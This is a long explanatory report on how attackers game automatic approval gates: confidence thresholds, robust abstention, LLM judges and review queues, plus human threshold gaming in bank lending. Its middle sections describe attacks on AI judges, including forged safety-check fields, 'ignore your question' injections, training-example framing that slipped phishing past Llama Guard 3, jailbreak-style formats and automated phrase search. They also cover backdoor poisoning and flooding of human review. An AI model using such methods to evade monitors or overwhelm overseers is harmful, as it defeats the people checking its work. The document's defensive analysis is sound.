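A confidence threshold fails under attack because confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, whether or not it is right. Pang and colleagues compare this with true confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If a model assigns 0.8 to "cat" and the image shows a dog, its confidence is 0.8 but its true confidence is at most 0.2.

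True confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to the correct label. Suppose we accept only answers with a confidence above 0.5. If an accepted answer is right, its true confidence equals its confidence, so it is also above 0.5. If the answer is wrong, the correct label gets at most the remaining probability, so true confidence is below 0.5. Together, the two numbers separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even under attack. In an experiment with adversarially trained models, rejecting images by their true confidence raised accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 88.8%.

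Nobody can compute true confidence in practice, because that requires the correct label. Pang and colleagues therefore train a second part of the network to estimate it. This part produces a correction factor A between 0 and 1, and the estimate is:

rectified confidence = confidence × A

The ideal A is 1 when the answer is right, and the true confidence divided by the confidence when it is wrong. If the network's A is within ξ/2 of the ideal, then among answers with a confidence above 1/(2 − ξ), every right answer still has a rectified confidence above 0.5 and every wrong answer has one below 0.5. With ξ = 0.1, that threshold is about 0.53.

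The guarantee applies only where A is accurate, and an attacker can try to mislead that part of the network too. In the paper's experiments, only about half of the attacked images met the guarantee's conditions. A second check that an attacker has to fool at the same time is useful, but the measured gain was much smaller than the theory might suggest. Under a standard attack, rectified confidence raised accuracy among accepted answers from 57.3% to 58.2%. Pang and colleagues also tried five attacks aimed at both parts of the network, and their method still did better than the alternatives.

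### When rejection has a cost

Most of this research counts rejecting an altered input as a success, however small the alteration. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can hide how easily a classifier is made to abstain. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of unaltered images and scored well under attack by the usual measure. But for 99.3% of the images, some change of at most 2% of the brightness range made it abstain. An attacker able to make such changes could therefore stop the system from classifying almost any of these images.

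Their alternative is to vary the penalty for a rejection with how much the input has changed. Rejecting an unaltered image is penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, and the penalty falls or stays the same as the alteration grows. The attacker can then do harm either by getting a wrong answer accepted or by forcing the model to reject an image that it should have been able to label. The total robust loss takes the worse of the two for each image and averages over all images.

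Abstaining near a boundary works well by this measure. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on unaltered images, every image is at least 6 from a boundary, the attacker can change an image by up to 8, and the model abstains within 2 of a boundary. A change of up to 4 leaves the image at least 2 from the boundary, so the model still labels it correctly. A larger change can take the image at most 2 past the boundary, so the model either labels it correctly or abstains. Chen and colleagues prove a general form of this result and show that no method can improve on it in the worst case. A wider abstain region protects better against large changes but leads to more rejections after small ones.

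A practical version rejects an image if a short attack of its own can change the label. The test attacks searched for images whose wrong label would survive this check. On CIFAR-10, penalizing rejections of images changed by up to 5% of the attacker's limit raised CCAT's loss from 0.72 to 1.00, meaning an attacker could force a wrong answer or a penalized rejection on every image. Adversarially trained models with ordinary confidence thresholds had a loss of 0.50, and the new method reduced this to 0.43. When the attacker could make changes twice as large as those used in training, the loss was 0.78.

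How much this matters for automatic approval depends on whether review is available and what it costs. When a self-driving car rejects a traffic sign, there may be nobody to review it. The retailer pays $3 to review a claim and loses $300 on a bad approval, so counting a rejection as equal to a bad approval would greatly exaggerate the cost of rejection. The comparison changes if the review queue is full, or if a payment settles before anyone can look at it.

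### More accurate but worse at ranking

Developers usually judge adversarial training by accuracy under attack. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) asked whether models that do well on this measure also abstain when they should. The relevant measure is adversarial selective risk, the selective risk on attacked inputs, which should be as low as possible while the model still accepts a required share of those inputs.

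Earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because each method came with its own network and training routine. Sournac and colleagues trained six existing methods and their own under the same conditions. They used two network designs, four ways of varying the training images, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained every model three times from different random starting points and tested it on unaltered images, images with ordinary damage such as blur and fog, and attacked images. The main attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

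Their main score is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), where lower is better. The curve shows accepted errors as a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, at each level of coverage. The score depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If a model gets a share e of the inputs wrong, some errors are accepted once coverage passes 1 − e, even with a perfect ranking, so the area is at least e²/2. Subtracting this minimum isolates the part due to ranking. The last two columns of this table show the result for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the larger network and the most basic variation of the training images.

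| Method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC | Best possible AUGRC | Excess due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT (standard adversarial training) | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 0.6 |
| AT-AWP | 53.6% | 11.6% | 10.8% | 0.9 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.8% | 11.1% | 1.7 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 1.5 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% | 1.7 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 14.0% | 12.3% | 1.7 |
| EV-AT (the new method) | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 0.7 |

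IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP make fewer errors than standard adversarial training but are worse at ranking their errors. Across both unaltered and attacked images and all four ways of varying the training images, IKL-AT raised accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90% compared with the standard method, but its AUGRC worsened from 7.85% to 8.00%. An organisation that chose the more accurate model could therefore end up with a worse automatic approval system.

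The damage is clearer when at most 5% of the accepted images may be misclassified. Sournac and colleagues measured what share of attacked images each model could accept within that limit. With one way of varying the training images, three of the strongest existing methods could accept only 18% to 26%. At the same accuracy, they could have accepted 53% to 58% if they had ranked every correctly classified image above every misclassified one.

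Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each label. These amounts set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of label probabilities are. With two labels, parameters of 3 and 1 give the first label an average probability of 75%, and so do 30 and 10, but the second pair represents much more evidence. During training, an attack searches for the input change that most alters the logarithms of these parameters, and the network learns to keep them stable. The gate accepts an answer if the average probabilities are concentrated enough on one label.

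On the combined scores, EV-AT reached an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52%, compared with 70.29% and 7.68% for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method. EV-AT's accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher and its AUGRC was 15% lower. It ranked its answers about as well as standard adversarial training did and much better than the other accurate methods.

Part of EV-AT's gain comes from a known technique that makes training robust to small changes in the network's weights. Without it, accuracy fell to 68.5% and AUGRC rose to 8.2%, about the same as TRADES-AWP under the same conditions. EV-AT's special training attack wasn't essential, since a conventional one gave a slightly better AUGRC.

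The tests probably make every method in the comparison look better than it is. AutoAttack is designed to change the predicted label, but not to keep the model confident afterwards. It also returns the original image whenever it fails, as Pang and colleagues note. The test set therefore mixes unaltered images, which the model often classifies confidently, with altered ones that may lie just across a decision boundary. These are easier to rank than images from an attacker who wants them to be both misclassified and accepted.

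Sournac and colleagues also prove that the decision to accept or reject cannot change if an attack moves the uncertainty score by less than the score's original distance from the threshold. This protects items far from the threshold, but the claims a fraudster can most easily push through start close to it.

### From pixels to claims, adverts and text

These results apply most directly when an attacker uploads an image file, such as a photograph of a damaged parcel or the picture in an advert. Even then, attackers in laboratory studies often have advantages that a fraudster lacks, such as a copy of the model or thousands of free attempts. However, researchers limit pixel changes so that a person would still see the same picture. Nobody looks at an automatically approved claim, so a fraudster can alter the image by any amount, provided that the refund still gets paid or the advert still sells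 the scam.

Text and forms may have no suitable measure of distance. Tramèr's proof requires the distance between two items to be the same in both directions, but removing the link from a spam message harms the spammer far more than adding one, so a suitable measure would have to depend on the direction of the change. The numerical results for small pixel changes don't apply to such cases, or to attacks on the confidence of language models, where the attacker changes words instead of brightness levels. The trade-off proved by Al Makdah and colleagues still applies, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker alters the inputs.

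The main measure, adversarial selective risk, is the error rate among accepted inputs. It is informative in image tests because the attacker alters every image and the model still labels many of them correctly. At the retailer's gate, fraudsters alter only bad claims, so every altered claim that the gate approves is an error. The risk among altered claims is therefore 100% whenever any are approved, and it cannot be used to tell a good gate from a poor one. The useful measure is the share of altered claims that the gate approves, which is 40% if fraudsters file 1,000 and 400 pass.

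Some theoretical work sets no limit on how much an adversary can change an input. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis that builds on work by Goel and colleagues, studies a model that learns from a stream of inputs. An adversary can insert any inputs, as often as they like, but cannot change the correct labels. This fits fraud well, since a bad claim stays bad however much someone alters it. Wrong answers and abstentions on ordinary inputs count against the model, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not. Under these rules, the model can achieve guarantees similar to those for a stream with no adversary.

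The guarantees require the model to receive the correct label after every input, including those on which it abstained. In the main results, the labels must also follow a fixed rule without errors, though Heinzler extends the approach to noisy labels for simple threshold rules. With an approval gate, the labels most likely to be missing are those of approved claims, because the retailer learns whether an approved claim was bad only if someone later disputes or checks it.

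## Language-model gates and the review queue behind them

The retailer could replace its refund model with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Staff would write the refund policy in ordinary words, and the LLM would apply it to each claim. But the policy and the customer's text would reach the LLM in one prompt, so a fraudster could use the damage description to influence its decision.

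### Where the confidence comes from

An LLM has no built-in approval score, so the designer has to choose a source for one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main options, including token probability. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. If the prompt asks whether a claim is sound and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.93, the gate can use 0.93 as the approval score. The model computes this probability from the whole prompt, so any word in the claim can shift it.

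Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but a gate can prompt the model for a numerical confidence score instead. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested how easily small changes to the text can move that score. They swapped in synonyms, introduced typing errors or added words to the instructions. Some attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%, and many also changed the answer. Most of the common defences they tried did nothing or made matters worse. However, they tried only to lower confidence, which would send a claim to review rather than get it approved. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are also now old.

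A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide even when nobody is attacking it. Lin and colleagues tested four models on multi-step tasks and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Models may also fail to act on their stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering despite high uncertainty and heavy penalties for mistakes, even when explicitly told to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. A designer should therefore have ordinary code compare the stated confidence with the threshold, instead of asking the model whether a person should look at the claim.

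The gate can also put the same question to the model several times and measure how often the answers agree:

confidence = samples that give the most common answer / all samples

If a model is asked the same question ten times and answers "sound" nine times, the confidence is 0.9. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, compared this method with others on four models that reason at length before answering. Rewording the question each time, or asking the model to state its confidence, gave little or no improvement over plain repetition. Part of the problem is that training with rewards tends to make a model repeat one answer, so agreement can be high even when the answer is wrong.

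Biéchy and colleagues improved on plain repetition by presenting harmless questions in formats borrowed from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The answers became more varied, and the best format reduced calibration error by 15.8% compared with plain repetition. They did this to help the operator, but it also means that a text's format can change how much the answers agree, even if the question stays the same. They did not test whether formatting could increase agreement on a wrong answer, which is what an attacker would want.

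Sampling also means a rejected claim can pass when resubmitted. Suppose the model labels a bad claim "sound" 70% of the time, and the gate approves a claim only if at least nine out of ten answers are "sound". The bad claim passes on 15% of attempts, so it has a 55% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

Finally, the designer can use a separate judge, a model whose only job is to rate the item, but the judge also has to read what the attacker wrote.

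An attacker may be able to pass the gate by leaving information out rather than adding it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical questions with no correct answer among the options, where the right response was to report insufficient information. The models often chose a wrong answer instead, frequently with confidence above 0.8. If a claims model behaves the same way, a fraudster could gain by omitting the detail that would expose the claim.

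### The same attacks on eight judges

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang et al., October 2026) compared eight judges under the same attacks. It focused mainly on Jev, a judge from TypeSafe AI that writes no text. A developer sets the questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. The others were five general-purpose LLMs (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models) and two classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2.

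TypeSafe AI publishes a set of questions and a routing policy for screening messages to a chatbot. Four questions each give the probability of a particular problem, such as a request for help with a crime, and a fifth rates the possible harm from 0 to 3. A message passes automatically if all four probabilities are below 0.35. If any probability is at least 0.35, the message goes to review, and if it is at least 0.70, the system takes the action set for that problem, such as blocking the message. A harm rating of 2 or more turns a review into a block. Because the policy is public, an attacker can look up both the questions and the threshold.

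The four tasks were screening messages, detecting instructions hidden in data, choosing between actions, and detecting phishing emails. Li and colleagues used 100 cases per condition and counted an attack as successful only if the judge had flagged the original item and then passed the altered one.

Crude attacks on message screening, such as telling the judge to ignore its question, rarely worked on any system. Forged data fields stating that a message had already passed a safety check got nothing past Jev. The most successful attack kept the harmful request but asked only for a general explanation, for teaching purposes, of why someone might do it. It got past GPT-6 Astra 56% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 54% of the time, but got past Jev only 9% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that passing such a message may be correct if the chatbot then gives only the general explanation.

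Before the attack, Jev flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests. The attack moved 12 of those from block to review and got 7 passed. Jev also outputs a confidence score for its harm rating, and an organisation could send every decision that scores below 0.7 to a person. Only one of the 19 changed decisions scored 0.7 or higher, and it was already going to review, so this check would have sent all seven passed requests to a person.

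Seven cases are too few to rely on. Even if a third of all such passes came with high confidence, there would be a 6% chance of seeing none in seven. The attack also used a fixed sentence, and none of the searches in the study looked for wording that lowers the risk scores while keeping confidence high.

Of the phishing emails that Jev had flagged, 19% passed with a forged safety result, 24% with a forged verdict from another moderation service, and 29% with both. Fields that claimed only authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3% to 5% through. The last column of this table also counts the emails that each judge missed without any attack, assuming that it would still miss them with the forgery.

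| Judge | Unaltered phishing emails flagged, out of 100 | Flagged emails that pass with both forgeries | Phishing emails that pass in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 62 | 29% | about 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64 | 33% | about 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 28% | about 56 |
| Three GLM judges | 77–81 | 8–11% | about 25–32 |

Most of the phishing that would get past Jev needs no attack. The attack rates are imprecise because Jev had flagged only 62 emails. The 95% confidence interval is 18% to 40% for both forgeries together and 15% to 35% for the forged verdict alone. The forgeries clearly work, but the sample is too small to show that combining them works better than using the forged verdict alone.

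The highest success rate in the study was against Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to classify unsafe content. Adding a sentence that described the email as a training example made the model miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged without it. The same sentence got no phishing emails past Jev. On another task, the sentence made Prompt Guard 2, which screens for attempts to manipulate a model, flag more of the attacks.

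Li and colleagues suggest that Jev resists attacks when there is a clear rule to check, and is more vulnerable when it has to weigh several clues together, such as an email's sender, links and tone. This is plausible, but they tested only one task of the second kind, with emails from one English collection. Two other differences between the tasks could also explain the result. Message screening included a question about attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, which the phishing task lacked, and two of the forgeries raised Jev's probability on that question. The thresholds also differed: a message passed only if every risk probability was below 0.35, while an email passed if its phishing probability was below 0.5.

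A stricter rule might have stopped some of the forged emails. For a question with two options, Jev's confidence is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the likelier answer. If the rule required a confidence of 0.7, an email would pass unread only if Jev gave it at least an 85% probability of being legitimate. Li and colleagues tested a confidence check only on message screening, so nobody knows how many forged emails would have met this standard. The retailer would have to test the check on its own refund claims, which, like phishing emails, can't be judged by any single clue.

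Jev answers in 0.7 seconds at very low cost, which also helps attackers experiment. In one test, a program added ready-made phrases to 50 blocked requests, making at most eight attempts on each and keeping the phrases that helped. It got 5 of them past Jev in about 200 seconds, for $0.05. When the program could see only Jev's decisions, it still got 4 through, so hiding the probabilities gave little protection. Against GPT-6 Astra, the program got 11 requests through with the probabilities and 14 without them.

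Resubmitting an unchanged message is more likely to work against the LLM judges than against Jev. When Li and colleagues sent the same messages again, Jev's decision changed in 1% of cases, while the LLM judges' decisions changed in about 5% to 9%.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

Low confidence revealed the requests that got past Jev, but successful attacks on other models often leave confidence high. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) left the evidence for a question unchanged and added one sentence, which they intended to be true but to make a key piece of evidence seem less conclusive. For example, the added sentence might correctly describe one part of a program as safe, which could lead the model to miss a flaw in another part.

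Researchers tested 18 models on medical research questions and on finding security flaws in code, trying up to ten attack sentences per question. The attack reversed an average of 54.9% of the correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% of those from open-weight models, which anyone can download. It worked less often when the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing the model's response. In that case, GPT-5.6-luna changed 36.6% of its correct medical answers, compared with 59.6% when the attacker could try ten sentences.

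A gate with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would stop some of these wrong answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, and gives the share of originally correct answers that ended up wrong with confidence above 0.8.

| Model | Task | Correct answers reversed | Share of those at 0.8 or above | Wrong and above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | Medical | 59.6% | 100% | 59.6% |
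| GPT-5.6-luna | Code | 57.6% | 91.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Medical | 52.1% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 82.8% | 87.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Medical | 66.3% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Code | 57.0% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The threshold would have stopped none of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong medical answers but nearly all of GPT-5.4-nano's wrong answers about code. With GPT-4.1, it would have worked well on one task and badly on the other. GPT-5.4-nano may still not be the best choice for a gate, because it may also give low confidence to its correct answers, and staff would then have to review almost everything.

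The models in this study output their confidence as part of the answer, whereas Jev calculates its confidence from probabilities. This difference might explain why Jev's confidence fell and theirs often didn't, but the two studies also used different tasks and attacks. Neither result reliably predicts how another gate would behave.

Asking several models to discuss a case may not help. Hu and colleagues had three models debate questions after the attack had misled one of them. They selected the cases so that half of the group decisions were wrong at the start. After the debate, 59.5% were wrong. The debate turned 23.7% of the correct decisions into wrong ones and corrected only 4.7% of the wrong ones, probably because all three models had read the same misleading sentence. Checking whether the sentence was true didn't help much, since most of the successful sentences had support in the source.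 A second check is more useful if it relies on something the attacker didn't write, such as the retailer's own delivery records.

### Changing who gets the case

When an organisation can send a case to several models or experts, learning to defer trains a router to choose the one that should handle it best. The router scores every candidate and picks the one with the highest score. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks on the router, in which an attacker changes the case slightly so that it goes to the wrong place. The attacker may aim for any poor choice or for a particular expert, such as one who knows little about the subject or a paid specialist who shares the fee with the attacker.

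In the tests, the chosen expert judged the unaltered case, so all the damage came from the routing. One test used small photographs in 100 classes, with a model and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its own classes, and one, the weak expert, covered only a few classes.

| Router | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack towards any wrong choice | Attack towards the weak expert |
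|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| SARD (robust training) | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

SARD is the training method that Montreuil and colleagues propose in reply. For each training case, it searches for the small change that most alters the gaps between the router's scores, and adds a penalty for that alteration:

training loss = ordinary routing loss + ν × largest change in the score gaps

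A larger ν puts more weight on stability. In this test, the robust router lost 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. The loss was smaller in a test on detecting objects in photographs, where the robust router scored 43.9 without an attack, compared with 44.4 for the standard router. Under attack, the robust router's score fell to 39.0 and the standard router's to 9.7. Like the other results for small numerical changes, these don't carry over to text.

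An approval gate is a simple router with two main destinations, automatic approval and the review queue. A fraudster who steers a bad claim towards automatic approval has made a shaped input. Steering harmless claims towards the review queue is a different attack, which works because real reviewers, unlike the simulated experts, have limited time.

### Filling the review queue

Suppose the retailer's staff can review 22,000 claims a week. In an ordinary week, 20,000 claims fall below the threshold and the staff review them all. If an attacker then files 4,000 harmless but suspicious-looking claims a week, the staff receive 24,000 and leave 2,000 unreviewed each week. After four weeks, the backlog is 8,000.

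The manager could hire more people or make customers wait, but lowering the approval threshold is cheaper. If moving it from 0.90 to 0.88 takes 2,000 claims a week out of the queue, the backlog stops growing. But bad claims that naturally score between 0.88 and 0.90 now pass without alteration, and everyone who still alters a claim needs to raise its score by 0.02 less, which saves them $40 per claim at the earlier price of $20 per 0.01. Altering bad claims that naturally score between 0.73 and 0.75 also becomes profitable.

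The manager could also pay the leftover claims unread. *Deterrence Effects of Auditing Rules* (Tan and Yim, 2010) studies a similar rule for tax audits. An authority can audit K reports and receives L suspicious ones. If L is no larger than K, it audits them all. Otherwise it picks K at random, so each suspicious report has a K/L chance of an audit. With a capacity of two, the chance is 67% for three suspicious reports, 50% for four and 25% for eight.

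In a laboratory experiment with students, this rule deterred as much tax evasion as auditing each low-income report with a fixed probability, and it needed fewer audits. But nobody in the experiment was trying to overload the auditor. An outsider who can easily add reports can lower everyone's chance of an audit.

For the retailer, K is 22,000. Suppose a fraudster gains $300 if the retailer pays a bad claim unread and loses $100 if a reviewer catches it, for example because the retailer closes the account. If a is the chance of a review, the expected gain is:

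300 × (1 − a) − 100 × a

This is positive when a is below 0.75. The table assumes 400 bad claims in the queue, in addition to the ordinary 20,000.

| Harmless claims added | Claims in the queue | Chance of review | Expected gain per bad claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,400 | 100% | −$100 |
| 4,000 | 24,400 | 90% | −$61 |
| 10,000 | 30,400 | 72% | $11 |
| 20,000 | 40,400 | 54% | $82 |

With 20,000 harmless claims in the queue, the 400 bad ones bring in about $32,900, so the attack is profitable only if each harmless claim costs the attacker less than about $1.64. At a retailer, every claim needs a real order, so the attack would probably lose money. It is much more realistic on a platform where anyone can post or send messages for free.

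The retailer can make the attack harder by having staff review the claims with the largest expected loss first, instead of choosing at random. Staff will then still reach most of the $300 claims, while small harmless ones wait. To get around this, the attacker has to file harmless claims that look at least as risky and as expensive as the bad ones. A limit on claims per customer also makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs more accounts.

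The table also assumes that staff read every claim with equal care. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when automated systems produce more than people can check. Reviewers start to trust the system's output too readily, and repeated requests for approval wear them down until they agree by reflex. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending more items to review beyond a certain point let more dangerous ones through.

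Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could push harmless messages into review by adding a sentence saying that the wording might sound alarming but the request was legitimate. The GLM judges then held back 19–31% of harmless requests, up from 9–12%. The rates for Jev and the GPT judges hardly changed, but Jev holds back 27% of harmless requests even without an attack, about as many as the GLM judges do under attack. An outsider can usually add such a sentence only to their own messages, so the extra work for staff also depends on how many messages the outsider can send.

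Outsiders who can contribute to the model's training data may also be able to send more cases to the reviewers. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that act on a model's answer only if they can prove that no small change to the input would alter it. Otherwise, the system abstains and passes the case to a fallback, which may be a person. Lorenz and colleagues added training examples that taught the model to become unstable whenever a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, appeared in the input. These examples made up 1% of the training data and reduced the share of answers with a proof by up to 95 percentage points. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing would miss the problem. The existing defences they adapted had little or no effect.

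### When the operator fakes uncertainty

A model's operator can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants without openly refusing them. The lender makes its model uncertain about that group, so the model abstains and the applicants go to a slow review with extra demands. Many may give up, and a regulator who only counts refusals would see nothing wrong.

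Their attack, called Mirage, trains the model normally on everyone outside the group. For people in the group, it pushes the model towards almost equal probabilities, with a small lead for the correct answer. With C possible answers, the target probabilities are:

correct answer: ε + (1 − ε) / C

each other answer: (1 − ε) / C

With two answers and ε = 0.2, the correct one gets a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The model still gives the correct answer, but a gate that requires 0.9 will abstain. In a test on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, so measuring overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

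A calibration test can reveal the attack, because the model is right about the targeted applicants far more often than its confidence suggests. In the confidence range where Mirage had placed them, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points, smaller than the gap for the target group alone because other applicants also scored in that range.

An auditor running this test must either trust the lender's figures or see its model, which the lender may want to keep secret. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to one model, which it cannot swap later. The auditor supplies cases with known outcomes, and the lender proves that its confidence scores for them come from that model. The protocol then groups the cases by confidence and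 compares confidence with accuracy in each group. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

The proof for the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case, so 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. The proof for a larger model, which predicted age from photographs of faces, would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or more than five weeks for 10,000.

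The auditor's cases must include enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed such people from the test set, the attack became much harder to detect. A large calibration gap doesn't prove intent, because a model can be badly calibrated by accident. The protocol also doesn't cover what happens after the model abstains. A lender with an honest model could still understaff the review queue and make its applicants wait just as long.

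## Threshold gaming in lending, tax and payments

False claims like those the retailer faces account for 4.5% of fraud dollars, about double their share a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), a payments news site's article about its own survey. That figure counts all false claims, including those that nobody altered to pass an automatic check. The evidence on thresholds is better in bank lending, company tax and welfare, where researchers can compare thousands of cases on both sides of a known cut-off.

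Most of the people in these cases changed a figure on a form, the amount of a deposit or the size of a company, rather than attacking a machine-learning model. They usually knew the cut-off or could easily learn it. As at the retailer's gate, the incentive was that a small change in one number leads to a large change in the outcome. But they had more control than most attackers, since a depositor can choose to pay in exactly $9,900, while a fraudster can influence a model's score only indirectly.

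### Loan officers who tried again

The most detailed evidence comes from a large European bank that used a formula to decide which consumer loans its staff could grant. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied all 242,011 applications it received between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The formula used only hard information, such as income, debts and credit history, and ignored the officer's impression of the applicant. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system rejected the application. The officer couldn't override the rejection but could change the details and request a new rating.

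Officers had a financial incentive to do this, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary that depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for improving the rating by one step, so most of the reward came from getting past the cut-off. The bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but it did not check each loan before granting it.

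The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but a risk-management system that officers generally didn't know about had recorded all 442,255 attempts. In one case from May 2009, a customer with debts of €23,000 asked for €4,000 and got a rating of 12, when the cut-off was 11. Within 13 minutes, the officer raised the recorded monthly income by €50 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, which gave an 11. The officer then rejected this version, changed the debts to €19,000 and got another 12, before putting the debts back to €10,000 and booking the loan.

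Officers also make honest typing mistakes, so repeated attempts alone don't prove manipulation. But on 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, without lowering the officers' targets. The table shows the average number of attempts, grouped by the application's first rating.

| First rating | Attempts with the cut-off at 14 | Attempts with the cut-off at 11 |
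|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

After the rule changed, officers made many more attempts on applications rated 12 to 14, which had passed under the old rule but failed under the new one. They made fewer attempts on those rated 15 or 16, which were now further from passing.

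Loans that had taken more than two attempts defaulted more often than other loans with the same final rating, and the difference was clear only at the cut-off. When the cut-off was 14, 12.1% of the loans rated 14 that had taken more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of the others. After the cut-off changed to 11, the rates for loans rated 11 were 10.1% and 7.8%. Officers might have looked for mistakes only after a rejection, which would also make repeated attempts move with the cut-off. But if they were only correcting mistakes, those loans should have defaulted no more often than others with the same rating.

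The pattern of changes suggests manipulation, although an officer who stopped checking as soon as an application passed could also produce ratings that were too good without inventing anything. Default was more likely when the officer had lowered the customer's recorded debts or living costs, which only required leaving something out. Increases in recorded income or assets, which required documents, did not predict default. Quick changes were also followed by more defaults than slow ones.

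Only 16% of the applications that failed at first had a passing rating by the last attempt. Even so, the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also finds that manipulation was widespread among officers, and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year.

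Paying loan officers by volume can also loosen lending standards when the officers have more say in the decision. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied an experiment in which a lender switched loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers made 31% more loans, the average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%.

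The retailer would face a similar risk if its own staff entered the details of refund claims and earned a bonus for closing cases quickly. Keeping every version of a claim would let the retailer look for the same pattern, but counting attempts would miss manipulators skilled enough to need only a few. At the European bank, loans defaulted more often when the officer had recently made heavier use of the rating system, perhaps because practice had taught officers which entries to change.

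### What a second reader was worth

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examines what happens to loans that narrowly avoid review, using 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank classed applications as green, yellow or red. Loan officers could grant green applications themselves, yellow ones needed a risk manager's approval, and the bank rejected red ones outright. The colour depended on a rating and on the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan divided by the value of the home). About 89% of the applications in the study were green and the rest were yellow.

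From May 2009, an application to borrow 90% to 100% of a home's value was green if its rating was 5 or better, and yellow if it was 6 to 8. Within two years, 4.36% of loans rated 5 defaulted, compared with 2.54% of those rated 6, although the loans rated 5 should have been safer. Berg estimates that review by a risk manager cut defaults by more than half, even though the managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw.

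Manipulation could explain part of this difference if officers altered their riskiest yellow applications to make them green. Berg had the officers' first entries, so he could work out each application's original colour. Correcting for the changes reduced the estimated effect of review only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Most of the extra defaults just past the threshold therefore came from ordinary bad loans that a second reader would have stopped. An automatic gate can still approve many bad items near its threshold even if it keeps out every shaped input.

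### Companies just below $10 million

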